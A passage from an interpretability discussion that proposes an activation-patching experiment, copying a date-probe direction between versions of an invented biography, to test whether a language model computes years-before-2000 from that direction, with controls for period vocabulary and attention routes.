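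A stricter version, proposed here and not taken from a published experiment, would require a numerical answer. A researcher could write a short biography of an invented person and change only the year of death, from 1700 to 1900 in steps of 25 years. The model would have to state how many years before 2000 the person died. The researcher would then copy the component along the probe's direction from the 1750 version into the 1800 version. If the model calculates its answer from that direction, the answer should rise from 200 to 250. Copying from the 1775 version instead should give 225.

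To establish this, the individual answers would have to be close to 225, not just their average. A model that answers 200 half the time and 250 the other half also averages 225, but it is switching between two dates rather than moving along a scale.

The reverse test would keep the year at 1800 and replace candles and carriages with electric lights and cars. Copying the component from this version into the original should leave the answer at 200 if the direction represents only the date. If the answer moves towards the present, the direction also encodes period vocabulary, and the model uses it to judge dates.

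Changing only the year does not remove every association, because "1914" is itself associated with the First World War. Asking for an exact number helps, since that association would not by itself lead a model to answer 86 rather than 84. A null result would need more careful interpretation, because the final token could still attend to the original year in the prompt. The researcher would have to block that route, as Niwa and colleagues did when they tested the shared shift.
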